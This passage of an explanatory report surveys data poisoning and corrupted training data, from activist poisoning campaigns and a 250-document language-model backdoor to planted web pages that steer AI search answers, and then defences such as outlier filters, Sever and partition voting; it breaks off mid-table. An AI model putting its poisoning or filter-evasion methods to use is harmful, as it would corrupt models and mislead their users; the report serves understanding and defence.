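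The researchers also trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 52.5% for a clean model. After training on instructions and conversations, the figures were 54.0% for the poisoned model and 51.3% for the clean one, so most of the effect had disappeared. The experiment measured a change in one opinion rather than a loss of general ability.

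### Poison Fountain and r/poisonai

Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, is an organised attempt to damage language models in general. It provides links that website owners can hide in their pages for crawlers to find. The links lead to a practically endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. Buggy code is a more sensible choice than gibberish because code models copy the bugs in their training data.

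The organisers of Poison Fountain believe that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that regulation can't stop it because the technology has already spread. "We want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems," they write on the project's website (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). They reportedly work for large American AI companies, but this claim comes from a single anonymous source who spoke to *The Register*, a technology news site. There is no public evidence that Poison Fountain has made a trained model worse, and Landymore notes that AI companies may be able to filter its output from their data.

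Members of a Reddit group called r/poisonai invent false stories and post them in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. The group started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). Reddit has not acted against the group, on the grounds that the posts are clearly satire. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that AI companies will put up with some poison because their models also learn grammar, vocabulary and jargon from Reddit.

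The main objection to these campaigns is that they may hurt people other than AI companies. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that large commercial developers filter their data, whereas hospitals, banks and government agencies often use narrower datasets with fewer checks. Poison meant for ChatGPT could do more harm there. It would also add to the misinformation that critics of AI already complain about. Poison Fountain's organisers would presumably answer that the damage is worth it if AI threatens humanity. That answer is less convincing if the largest models, which they fear most, are also the hardest to poison.

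### Traps for crawlers

Some website owners set traps mainly because crawlers overload their servers. A trap, also called a tarpit, is a set of automatically generated pages whose links lead only to more generated pages. The programmer Gergely Nagy told Ars Technica that AI crawlers were using nearly all of his server's bandwidth (*AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*). He built a trap called Iocaine, inspired by an earlier one called Nepenthes, and says it immediately eliminated about 94% of the bot traffic. Iocaine is also meant to poison AI models with nonsense text.

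To see how much nonsense crawlers would collect, Dan Silvers created a website for a fictitious company, with text-heavy pages put together at random from lists of prepared content. The site served about a billion requests in five months, as Silvers (2026), in *Feeding the Crawlers*, reports. These were some of the largest totals:

| Crawler | Requests |
|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 247.6 million |
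| OpenAI (GPTBot) | 150.7 million |
| Tencent | 97.1 million |
| Anthropic (ClaudeBot) | 63.1 million |
| Amazon | 41.6 million |

Alibaba's crawler identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, so its total depends on Silvers' attribution.

These numbers are large even compared with a modern training set. If each page that OpenAI's crawler fetched contained 1,000 tokens, the crawler collected about 150 billion tokens from one hobby project, equal to 1% of a 15-trillion-token training set. But a company may not train on the pages it fetches. Pages built from the same lists are very repetitive, and a developer can discard them all at once by excluding the site.

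### False answers from live search

In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed an AI summary saying that Donald Trump had died of rabies, a story that members of r/poisonai had invented. This almost certainly involved no change to a trained model, though the case is often cited as a successful poisoning of AI.

Many AI search tools look up web pages when a user asks a question and give the text to a language model along with the question. A false page can then lead to a false answer without changing the model's weights. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) reports that DuckDuckGo's answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49. The answer appeared less than three weeks after the supposed death, on 7 June. DuckDuckGo said that its tool had been "deliberately tricked" and fixed the result. Dellinger (2026) reports in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* that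 the company's AI products rely on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. The fix is therefore unlikely to have involved retraining them.

Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who published an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. That is far too fast for training, so despite the post's title, the chatbots probably found the ranking through live search. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes research in which a short text in a single Reddit comment could make AI tools recommend spam or scams.

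One page can have this much influence because a search tool reads only a few pages for each question, and the false page may be the only one on an obscure or invented subject. During training, the same page is one of billions. The search company can also correct the answer by removing the page, but a developer may have to retrain a model to remove what it learned from the page.

### Achievable and necessary amounts

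All the measured ways into a large dataset give an outsider much less than the amounts that caused general damage in experiments.

| Amount an outsider could control | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|
| Images on expired domains, $60 a year | 0.01% |
| Images on expired domains, $1,000 (LAION-400M, COYO-700M) | at least 0.05%, 0.10% |
| Images on all expired domains (LAION-400M, COYO-700M) | 0.71%, 1.51% |
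| Edited Wikipedia articles in Dolma 3 | 0.004% of documents |
| Comments on every crawled page that has them | about 0.1% of words |

The last two rows are rough calculations. The Wikipedia estimate is the share of articles that would be affected (6.5%) times Wikipedia's share of the documents (0.067%). The comment estimate assumes that pages with comments pass the filters about as often as other pages. In that case, at most 3.4% × 71.9%, or 2.4%, of the documents in the finished dataset could contain a planted comment. A 37.5-word comment is 5% of a 750-word document, so planted comments could make up about 0.12% of all words. To reach this, an attacker would have to post on every crawled page that has comments.

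| Amount in an experiment | Share (λ) | General damage |
|---|---|---|
| Computed images, CIFAR-10 (Engstrom and colleagues) | 2.5% | accuracy 14 points lower |
| Computed images, CIFAR-10 (TGDA) | 2.9% | accuracy 5.5 points lower |
| Random labels, ImageNet (Chen and colleagues) | 10% | accuracy 1.4 points lower |
| Random tokens, GPT-2 (Ru and colleagues) | 5% | loss about 0.2% higher |
| Five repeated noise tokens, 35 layers (Zhang and colleagues) | 5% | 3 of 20 training runs diverged |

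The strongest computed poison made up 2.5% of its dataset, 250 times the 0.01% of LAION-400M that $60 would buy. If the damage shrank in proportion to the share, it would fall from 14 points to about 0.06. Nobody has tested computed poison at such a low share in a dataset of this size, so the real figure could be higher or lower. An attacker who buys expired domains would also have less control than in the strongest of these experiments, because they would control the images but not the captions.

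Just 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try commenting on between 100,000 and a million web pages to get that many comments into a training set, which is feasible with automation. The 250 documents were much longer than a typical comment, though, so 250 comments might not be enough.

Small or specialised datasets are more vulnerable to general damage. Expired domains hosted between 3.7% and 6.5% of the images in three older face datasets, which is above the 3% poisoning rate used in many experiments. A model trained mostly on Wikipedia would also be more exposed than one trained on Dolma 3. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, so if 6.5% of its articles had contained bad edits, those articles would have made up nearly 5% of BERT's training text, assuming they were of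 average length. An edit of only a sentence or two would still have left most of each article intact.

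## Why can corrupted data stay unnoticed?

Researchers can measure an accuracy drop because they can train a second model on a clean version of the data. A developer with a scraped dataset usually has only one version. If a new classifier scores 94.3%, the developer can't tell whether clean data would have given 94.4% or 96%. Loss divergence is hard to miss, and the attention scores may show its cause, but most damage from bad data is less obvious.

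### Chance differences between training runs

Two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models, because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a nine-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. The average test accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) tried 10,000 seeds with a similar network and got accuracies from 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard also fine-tuned three pre-trained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds each. The standard deviations were about 0.1 points, which probably understates the variation because each network's runs all started from the same pre-trained weights.

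Several measured accuracy drops are about this small. At ε = 3%, Lu and colleagues' label flip lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.16 points, and error-minimising noise lowered it by 0.19. If poison lowers the average accuracy by 0.16 points and single runs have a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between one clean run and one poisoned run has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.15 ≈ 0.21. The poisoned model then scores higher in about 23% of comparisons. Averaging eight runs on each dataset would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to 0.075, small enough for the drop to stand out, but a developer with no clean dataset can't make the comparison.

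The variation comes mostly from the small size of the test set. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and found that a lucky seed on one half had almost no advantage on the other. The best quarter of runs on the first half did only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Fully trained networks make their errors on different images almost independently, like tosses of differently weighted coins. If a share eᵢ of the runs misclassifies image i, the variance of the accuracy on n test images is

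(1/n²) Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ).

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149. Jordan estimates that the standard deviation would be only 0.033 points with unlimited test images. A drop of 0.16 points is therefore a real loss of quality, about five times the natural variation between models. It would be clear on a test set of a million images, where the standard deviation would be about 0.04 points.

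Models trained the same way vary more in accuracy on images unlike their training data. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18 on ImageNet and estimated that the standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Chen and colleagues found that the harm from mild label noise in pre-training appeared on unfamiliar images of this kind, where it is hardest to distinguish from chance variation between training runs.

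Developers of language models can seldom afford to repeat a training run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls retraining large models with new seeds too expensive, and proposes instead measuring how much scores vary between the last few saved versions of the model from a single run. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) relied on single runs, but repeated the last tenth of one run three times with different data. The average score over ten tasks stayed between 55.5% and 55.7%, while the score on one set of science questions ranged from 73.8% to 75.1%. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), runs with three different seeds had average scores of 54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5%.

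Small tests are much less reliable. With 1,000 questions, the choice of questions alone gives a margin of error of about 3.4 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice as large.

### Errors in the validation set

The validation set usually comes from the same collected data as the training set, so it contains the same kinds of errors. Random errors make a good model look worse than it is. If the errors are systematic, a bad model can get a perfect score by learning them, because its wrong predictions match the wrong validation labels.

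Suppose that a classifier with ten classes has a true accuracy of 95%, and that a tenth of the validation labels have been replaced with labels drawn at random from all ten classes. On the 90% of examples with their original labels, the model scores 95%. On the rest, it agrees with the random label one time in ten. Its measured accuracy is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865, or 86.5%.

With 9% of the test labels wrong, even a perfect model would score only 91%. If the training labels contain the same noise, the developer might blame them for an 8.5-point drop that the test labels caused. The model may have learned to classify well despite the noise. Comparisons between models still work, because random errors shrink every difference by the same proportion. A model that is really one point better will score about 0.9 points higher.

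Now suppose that 5% of the images show coyotes and that annotators labelled all of them as wolves. One model learns this error and gets everything else right. Another model recognises coyotes correctly. The validation set ranks them in the wrong order:

| Model | Score with correct labels | Score with the faulty labels |
|---|---|---|
| Has learned the error | 95% | 100% |
| Recognises coyotes | 100% | 95% |

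A developer who cleaned only the training data would see validation accuracy fall by five points and might undo the improvement. If the developer also corrects a share q of the coyote validation labels, the first model scores 95 + 5(1 − q) per cent and the second scores 95 + 5q per cent. The second model, which is better, gets the higher score only if q is more than one half.

Real test sets also contain wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, then had people check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers had used for nearly a decade. The errors could change which model looks best. On corrected labels, ResNet-18 would beat the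 larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by 6%. Larger networks may reproduce more of the annotators' systematic mistakes, which would explain this result. The study measured how wrong labels affect the evaluation of models, which can lead developers to choose a worse one.

Some researchers who built tools to detect covid-19 from chest images made a mistake similar to the one in the coyote example. The machine-learning researcher Derek Driggs and colleagues examined 62 studies in detail. According to IEEE Spectrum, 16 of them used children's lungs as the healthy examples without mentioning it, while the patients with covid-19 were adults. A model can score well on such data by telling children from adults. The contents of the dataset strongly suggest that the children's images did harm, but do not prove it. Driggs and colleagues found none of the 62 fit for medical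 use, though poor study design was also a reason. Another review, of 232 algorithms for diagnosing covid-19 or predicting how ill patients would become, also found none fit for clinical use, as MIT Technology Review (2021) reported.

### Health records of unknown origin

Medical researchers have trained at least 125 published prediction models on two datasets, one on strokes and one on diabetes, that may not describe real patients. Both came from Kaggle, a site where anyone can upload data. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student in Australia, found them while looking for data for his own research and could not trace their original source.

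*Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) checked both datasets against nine standard requirements for reporting the origin of medical data. According to QUT (2026), Gibson's university, the datasets met none of them. They had no information on when, where, why or how the records were collected. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that they also contained thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values, which is unusual for real medical records. Some papers that used the stroke data gave conflicting origins for it. For example, two named clinics in Bangladesh, and another named the consulting firm McKinsey.

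Duplicates can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a fifth of the test records have exact copies in the training data, and the model has memorised those copies. If it is right about 75% of new patients, it will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 75% = 80% on the test.

Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited another. Eleven models became computer or phone tools, and two stroke calculators were still online in July 2026, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. The harm to these models is inferred. If the records are invented, the predictions could be badly wrong, but measuring the error would require testing the models on real patients.

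The datasets became harder to question as more researchers used them. When Gibson and his supervisor, Adrian Barnett, raised concerns about one paper, its corresponding author replied with a list of 25 other articles that had used the same data. In July 2026, researchers justified using the stroke dataset in another paper by calling it "widely adopted". They cited its use in more than 100 articles, a number they had taken from Barnett's criticism of the dataset, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026). The models also appear in 86 review articles, whose readers are unlikely to check the original data.

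A third Kaggle dataset supposedly contained photographs of people who had had a stroke. It included pictures of Sylvester Stallone, George Clooney and people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis with a different cause. Barnett told Kaggle that the data was nonsense, but Kaggle removed it only after a dental journal complained that some of the pictures infringed its copyright.

By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles that used the stroke and diabetes datasets. The stroke dataset was still online later that month. Kaggle said the datasets did not violate its terms, and that it intended synthetic datasets for software development, not medical research. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out whether such cases are common.

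### Web text in less common languages

Developers often collect web text in languages that nobody on their team can read. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (*Quality at a Glance*, 2021) checked samples by hand from 205 collections of text in five major public datasets, where each collection covered one language or language pair. At least 15 collections contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half the sentences were of acceptable quality. Many also had wrong or ambiguous language labels.

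Even people who didn't speak the languages could easily detect these problems, which had lasted because too few people had looked. Kreutzer and colleagues examined the text rather than models trained on it, so the harm to models is inferred. But it is hard to see how a model could learn a language from a collection with no usable text.

Some Wikipedia editions consist largely of pages produced by software. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, treated every non-English edition as if it were ordinary web text. They removed characters from the wrong writing system, then exact and near-duplicate articles. This removed 29% of the articles but only 12% of the characters, since many of the articles were short. Some large editions lost far more to the check for near-duplicates:

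| Edition | Articles | Near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Cebuano | 6.1 million | 80% |
| Vietnamese | 1.3 million | 58% |
| Swedish | 2.6 million | 47% |
| Dutch | 2.1 million | 35% |

Most of the affected editions are known to contain many articles written by bots, which fill in a template with facts about a subject such as a town or region. These articles may be accurate, but a model learns little more than the template from thousands of them. The check for exact duplicates alone removed almost 60% of the Yorùbá edition's 33,819 articles. Many of the removed articles consisted of a single word meaning "reference".

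Google apparently trained a multilingual version of BERT on the unfiltered editions. Tatariya and colleagues trained models on filtered and unfiltered text. The models trained on filtered text mostly did as well or better, with the largest gains in the lowest-quality editions. This is direct evidence that the removed text did harm, though the harm was fairly mild in most languages. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024) describes earlier tests on Arabic, in which models trained on articles written by bots or translated from templates did worse than models trained on articles written by people.

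Machine translation is a growing source of bad text. Volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. For Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, the magazine estimated that more than two thirds of the longer Wikipedia pages contained machine-translated passages. A more systematic count in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) found that bots or Wikipedia's translation tool had probably produced 44 of 106 Swahili articles. That count covers only how the articles were created, and editors may since have corrected some of the translations.

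Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) points out that some of the people who add these pages want to help their language but do not speak it well enough to spot the errors. Developers then collect the pages to improve their models in that language. A model trained on bad translations may produce more of them, but the evidence for this loop is so far mostly indirect.

Average scores can hide even a total failure in one language. If Yorùbá makes up 0.1% of a multilingual test, a model that gets every Yorùbá question wrong loses at most 0.1 points overall, which is less than the difference in score between two ordinary training runs.

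### Junk in a tokenizer and a phrase from a bad scan

Outsiders can sometimes detect bad data from the traces it leaves in a finished system, for example in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers usually build a tokenizer's vocabulary by starting with very small pieces of text and repeatedly joining the most frequent adjacent pair, so a long phrase becomes a single token only if it is very common in the text used to build the vocabulary.

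Ru and colleagues report that the Chinese text used to build the tokenizer for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, contained a considerable amount of nonsense. OpenAI has published the vocabulary but not the text, so the tokens are the main evidence. Each junk token takes a place in the vocabulary that a useful word could have had. Any further harm to GPT-4o is inferred, since a model's training text can differ from the text used to build its tokenizer.

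A scanning error has affected language models more directly. When two papers published in *Bacteriological Reviews* in the 1950s were digitised, software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next, producing the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy". The term also appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

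Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, had several language models continue passages from the original papers. GPT-3 consistently produced the false term, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still repeated it. Snoswell and colleagues compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

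Here the harm to models was measured, but only narrowly. The prompts came from the papers with the scanning error, so the test mainly shows that the models had learned the faulty text, not how often they would use the term in other contexts. Even so, the term had appeared in 22 papers by April 2025, and Snoswell and colleagues suspect that AI models helped to spread it.

Such an error can survive among trillions of correct tokens because almost none of them contradict it. Few authors have a reason to write that vegetative electron microscopy does not exist. Even publishers did not always recognise the mistake. Elsevier defended the term before issuing a correction. Another publisher, MDPI, corrected it to "scanning electron microscopy" in one article, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*.

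### Why size hides faults

The larger a dataset is, the smaller the share of it that anyone can inspect. LAION-5B contains 5.85 billion image-caption pairs. Looking at each pair for one second would take about 185 years.

Inspecting a random sample usually reveals common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If a share p of the examples is faulty, the chance that a sample of n contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the sample must contain about 3/p examples.

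| Faulty share of the data | Examples to inspect |
|---|---|
| 5% | 60 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% (images on expired domains for $60 a year) | 30,000 |
| 0.00025% (1,000 images in LAION-400M) | 1.2 million |

These numbers apply only if the inspector recognises a fault on sight, which is realistic for gibberish but not for clean-label poison, an invented medical record or a plausible technical term. It also helps to sample the relevant part of the data. A sample of 1,000 documents from a whole web crawl may contain no Yorùbá at all, but if the Yorùbá part has no usable text, a few dozen sentences from it would be enough to show this.

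Developers therefore rely on automatic quality scores. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how developers assembled three large image datasets without manual labelling. The makers of LAION-5B used CLIP to score how well each caption matched its image and discarded the poor matches. DataComp, a project for comparing ways of selecting data, started with 12.8 billion image-caption pairs, and one of its standard methods keeps the 30% with the best CLIP scores. For DINOv2, developers selected 142 million images from 1.2 billion by their similarity to images in trusted collections such as ImageNet.

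These scores measure resemblance to other data, not accuracy. A caption of random characters would get a low score, but a photograph of a coyote captioned "wolf" would probably get a high one. If CLIP had learned the same mistake from web captions, it might even score "wolf" above the correct caption. Automatic selection therefore tends to remove random noise, which does the least harm, and keep systematic errors.

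A fault in a trusted source can also affect the tools developers use to judge other data. Developers often use Wikipedia as the standard of good writing when they filter web pages. Tatariya and colleagues note that a widely used program for sorting Common Crawl pages by language was also trained on Wikipedia. If a Wikipedia edition is full of bad translations, a program trained on it may accept similar web pages as good examples of the language and reject the writing of fluent speakers.

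Comparing a model with its competitors doesn't solve this problem, because many developers use the same sources. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 come from different companies, yet both repeated the scanning error "vegetative electron microscopy". A developer who relied on their agreement would have concluded that it was a real technique.

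## Do filtering and robust training work?

Filters remove many accidental outliers, but an attacker who knows the filter can design poison that passes it. Robust training limits the damage from such poison, though it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on clean data. Cinà and colleagues point out that most defences counter only one kind of attack, and that few researchers have tested them against attackers who know the defence.

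### Removing points far from the class centre

The simplest kind of sanitisation assumes that harmful examples look unusual. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied a filter for two classes that works as follows:

1. Average the inputs in each class to find the class's centre.
2. Remove every example that is too far from the centre of its own class (the sphere test).
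3. Draw a line through the two centres and remove every example that lies too far from its centre along that line (the slab test).
4. Train on the remaining examples.

The slab test is useful because inputs have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, most of which don't help to tell the classes apart. An example can be at a normal overall distance from the centre of its class but unusually far from it in the direction that separates the classes.

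Steinhardt and colleagues also derived a limit on the damage that any poison can do after passing such a filter. Suppose that training on the clean data and the poison produces weights ŵ. Let w be any other weights, and let M(w) be the highest loss under w of any example that the filter would accept. Then

L_clean(ŵ) ≤ L_clean(ŵ) + ε L_poison(ŵ) ≤ L_clean(w) + ε L_poison(w) ≤ L_clean(w) + εM(w).

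The first step holds because a loss is never negative. The second holds because ŵ is the set of weights that minimises the total loss in training. The third holds because every poison example passed the filter. The developer can then search for the w that minimises the right-hand side.

For example, suppose that some w has a clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 1.5 on every acceptable example. With ε = 3%, the poisoned model's clean loss is at most 0.03 + 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.075. With the usual loss for a support vector machine, every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so the model misclassifies at most 7.5% of the clean training data.

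This limit assumes that the model does about as well on new data as on its training data, and that the filter doesn't remove important clean examples. It also requires a loss with a single minimum, which rules out neural networks. The developer needs a clean dataset to calculate the limit, so the limit is more useful for comparing filters in advance than for certifying a finished model.

### Filters that trust poisoned averages

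The first tests used an idealised filter that knew the true class centres. Even at ε = 30%, no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried raised the error above 4% on MNIST's 1s and 7s or on Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs. The calculated upper limits on the error were 7% and 10% respectively. But on IMDB, a collection of film reviews, an attack with ε = 3% raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, which gives an attacker many ways to poison the data without being caught by the filter.

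A real filter has to estimate the centres from data that include the poison. If two classes are the same size and an attacker adds all the poison to one of them, poison at ε = 30% makes up 37.5% of that class and moves its centre 37.5% of the way towards the poison. This also turns the line between the centres, so the slab test starts to accept examples it would have rejected. Against a filter with estimated centres, an attack at ε = 30% raised the error from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish.

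When ε = 3%, the poison makes up less than 6% of the class, and the centre moves much less. Steinhardt and colleagues could still guarantee a low loss on both image datasets for ε up to 5%.

### Clustered poison

The same researchers then showed that small amounts of poison can pass a much wider range of filters. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested the sphere and slab filters and three others. One removed examples far from their nearest neighbours, another removed those with a high training loss, and the third removed those that didn't fit the main patterns of variation in the data.

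The attacks place poison examples close together, so each has near neighbours and looks normal to a filter that removes isolated points. The examples are also chosen to do as much harm as possible while staying within the limits of the sphere and slab filters.

Adding poisoned data equal to 3% of the training set raised the error of a linear support vector machine from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, whichever of the five filters the developer used. Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class, so it removed more examples than the attacker had added. Older attacks that were not designed to evade the filters failed against them.

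High training loss was a poor sign that an example was poisoned, because the trained model may have learned to fit the poisoned examples well. Penalising large weights, a common way to limit the influence of single examples, sometimes made the attack more effective. The penalty leaves the model less able to fit a few odd examples without changing its other predictions.

These results assume an attacker who knows the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. They also depend on the dataset. One attack raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% but had no noticeable effect on the digits 1 and 7, where the two classes are far apart.

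Accidental outliers are much easier to filter than deliberate poison because they aren't coordinated, as Koh and colleagues point out. In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) found that when they added only a little poison to a drug-discovery dataset, every filter they tried gave a better model than training on the original data. This is probably because the filters also removed a few natural outliers that were already in the original data.

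### Sever: looking at gradients

Sever removes examples according to their effect on training, whatever their inputs look like. It repeats these steps:

1. Train the model as usual.
2. Calculate each example's gradient gᵢ at the finished weights, and subtract the average gradient ḡ.
3. Find the direction v in which the gradients vary most.
4. Give each example the score ((gᵢ − ḡ) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train again.

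The method works because poison has to exert a strong, consistent influence to change the weights. With 100 clean examples and three poison examples, the gradients must add up to zero at the finished weights, so if the clean ones average −0.3 in some direction, the poison ones must average +10. If clean gradients typically vary by about 1, a clean example scores about 1 in this direction and a poison example scores about 100. The gradients from random label noise don't share a direction like this.

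Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that, with high probability, Sever finds weights at which the gradient on clean data is nearly zero. The limit on the remaining gradient grows with σ√λ, where σ measures how much the clean gradients vary and λ is the share of poisoned data. The number of weights doesn't appear in this expression, whereas most simple outlier filters get worse as the number of dimensions increases. Because of the square root, cutting the poison share by three quarters only halves the limit. For a neural network, a gradient near zero doesn't guarantee a good model.

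Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on Enron with attacks like those Koh and colleagues had developed. At ε = 1%, the worst attack raised the error from 3% to 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other filters. At ε = 3%, most attacks left the error at or below 7%, but six raised it further, to as much as 13.5%. In those cases, the first model classified some of the poison correctly, so those examples had a gradient of zero and Sever couldn't detect them. They became easy to detect once the other poison was gone, and a third round of removal kept the error at or below 7.4%. Diakonikolas and colleagues decided how many examples to remove using the true poison ratio, which a developer wouldn't normally know.

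Gradient Canceling, which computes poisoned data that keeps a model at chosen bad weights, did more damage. Lu and colleagues tested it against Sever on MNIST, with and without clipping the poison's pixel values to the normal range. The table shows accuracy drops in percentage points.

| Model | ε | No defence | Sever | Clipped poison | Clipped poison, Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3% | 22.79 | 12.81 | 11.28 | 9.66 |
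| Logistic regression | 10% | 63.83 | 59.79 | 26.77 | 25.53 |
| Three-layer network | 3% | 6.10 | 3.22 | 3.25 | 2.26 |
| Convolutional network | 3% | 9.55 | 5.55 | 5.87 | 4.36 |
| Convolutional network | 10% | 20.10 | 16.55 | 12.50 | 11.32 |

Clipping alone helped about as much as Sever at ε = 3% and considerably more at ε = 10%. It needs no extra training, so a developer should check pixel values first. Sever did little against poison whose pixel values were already within the normal range.

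Sever probably weakens at higher ratios because the attack then requires less influence from each poison example. To cancel the clean gradient, the poison's average gradient must be 33 times as large as the clean average at ε = 3%, but only ten times as large at ε = 10%. Lu and colleagues also computed their poison without taking Sever into account, so an attack designed to avoid it might do more damage.

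### Noise-tolerant losses

Another approach keeps every example but limits how much any one of them can affect the model. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the example's label. This loss has no upper limit, so it is very high for a wrong label with a probability near zero. The simplest noise-tolerant loss, 1 − p, never exceeds 1.

This loss has a useful property when labels are random. The probabilities for m classes add up to 1, so the losses for all m possible labels add up to m − 1, whatever the model predicts. With ε random labels per clean one, the average loss on an image is therefore

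(1 − p_true)/(1 + ε) + ε(m − 1)/(m(1 + ε)).

The second term is a constant, so the random labels don't change which weights are best, no matter how many there are. But with −log p, they make the best model less confident, although its most probable answer stays the same.

The disadvantage of using 1 − p as the loss is slow learning. When the model gives the correct label a probability of 1%, the gradient of −log p with respect to that label's score has a magnitude of 0.99, while the gradient of 1 − p has a magnitude of only 0.0099, a hundred times smaller. The model therefore learns little from labels to which it gives a low probability, including correct labels on difficult or rare examples. A common compromise is the loss (1 − p^q)/q, which equals 1 − p when q = 1 and approaches −log p as q approaches 0.

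Other methods for random labels rely on networks tending to learn the general pattern before they memorise exceptions. One of these, which worked well on Li and Wang's blood-cell data, keeps the model close to its early predictions.

None of this helps if the most common label is wrong, because a model that minimises 1 − p gives all its probability to that label. Clean-label poison has correct labels, so the proof doesn't apply to it either.

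Cinà and colleagues describe a related method that limits each example's gradient to a maximum size C. Training can then settle only where the average limited gradient of the clean data is no larger than εC, because the poison cannot cancel more than that. This rules out many bad sets of weights when ε is small. Researchers first developed the method to protect privacy, since it also limits how much a model learns about any one person.

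### Deep Partition Aggregation: voting

The defences described so far give no guarantee for any particular prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a defence that does, usually called DPA. It divides the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote.

A hash function, a fixed rule that turns each example into a number, determines which part the example belongs to. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by k. The part depends only on the example's content, so adding one image cannot move another to a different part.

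One added or removed example therefore changes one part, and at most one model's vote. In the worst case, that model switches from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result cannot change as long as the number of added or removed examples is at most

(n₁ − n₂)/2, rounded down.

Levine and Feizi break ties in favor of the class with the lower label number. If the runner-up has a lower label number than the winner, it needs only a tie to win, so the limit becomes (n₁ − n₂ − 1)/2, rounded down.

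Suppose nine models classify a digit. Six vote for 7, two for 1 and one for 9. Because 1 wins ties against 7, the prediction is safe against (6 − 2 − 1)/2 = 1.5, rounded down to one added image. Two added images could switch two models from 7 to 1, and 1 would then win a four-to-four tie. If 9 had received two votes and 1 only one, the prediction would have been safe against two added images. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the altered image may end up in a different part.

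This guarantee holds for any poison, including poison by an attacker who knows everything about the system. But each model has very little data to learn from:

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that half the test images can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
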